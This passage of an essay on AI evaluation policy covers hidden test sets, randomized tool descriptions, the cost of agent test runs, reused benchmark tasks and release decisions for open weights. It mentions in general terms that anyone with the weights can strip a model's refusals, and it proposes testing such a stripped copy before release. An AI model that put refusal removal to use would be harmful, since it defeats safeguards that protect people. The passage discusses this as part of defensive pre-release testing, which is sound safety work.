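Hidden tasks are the obvious way to keep models from memorizing a test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The program starts with models that handle images as well as text, so it does not yet provide hidden tests for agents. Testers can also change the names, descriptions and argument order of the tools in each run. The K2-Horizon developers do this in training so that their models read each tool's description instead of relying on a memorized format. The same method would make a test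 harder to memorize.

#### The cost falls on small developers

Running the tests is cheap. Four sets of 300 tasks, with each task run three times in each of two harnesses under each of three system prompts, come to 21,600 runs. Also testing a four-bit copy doubles this to 43,200. At 1.25 cents per run, the cost of a typical run on Claude Haiku 5.5, the total would be $540. With 1,000 tasks in each set, it would be $1,800.

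Building realistic tasks is the larger expense, but a small developer can avoid much of it by reusing public work. The K2-Horizon team, for example, adapted its 311 agent tasks from five existing benchmarks. To reuse EffectWorld's rules, a developer would need a declaration of what each tool does. Many tools already have rough labels, because the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found these labels too coarse to describe what a call does, so a tester would have to write better ones for the tools in the test. A public institute could write these labels once and share them with all developers.

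#### Open weights cannot be recalled

Because developers cannot recall downloaded weights, they should run longer tests and set stricter limits before an open release.

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer should also run the harmful tasks on a copy with the refusals removed, to measure how much damage the model can do. Anyone with the weights can remove most of the refusals, as other people had done to some of the models that David and Gervais tested. Passing the test with refusals intact therefore offers little protection against someone determined to misuse the model.

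If the altered copy can do serious damage, more refusal training won't solve the problem, and the developer should keep the model on its own servers. If the copy can do no more damage than similar models people can already download, withholding the weights would prevent little deliberate misuse. The other tests would then decide the release, since they measure the harm the model would do to people who use it honestly.
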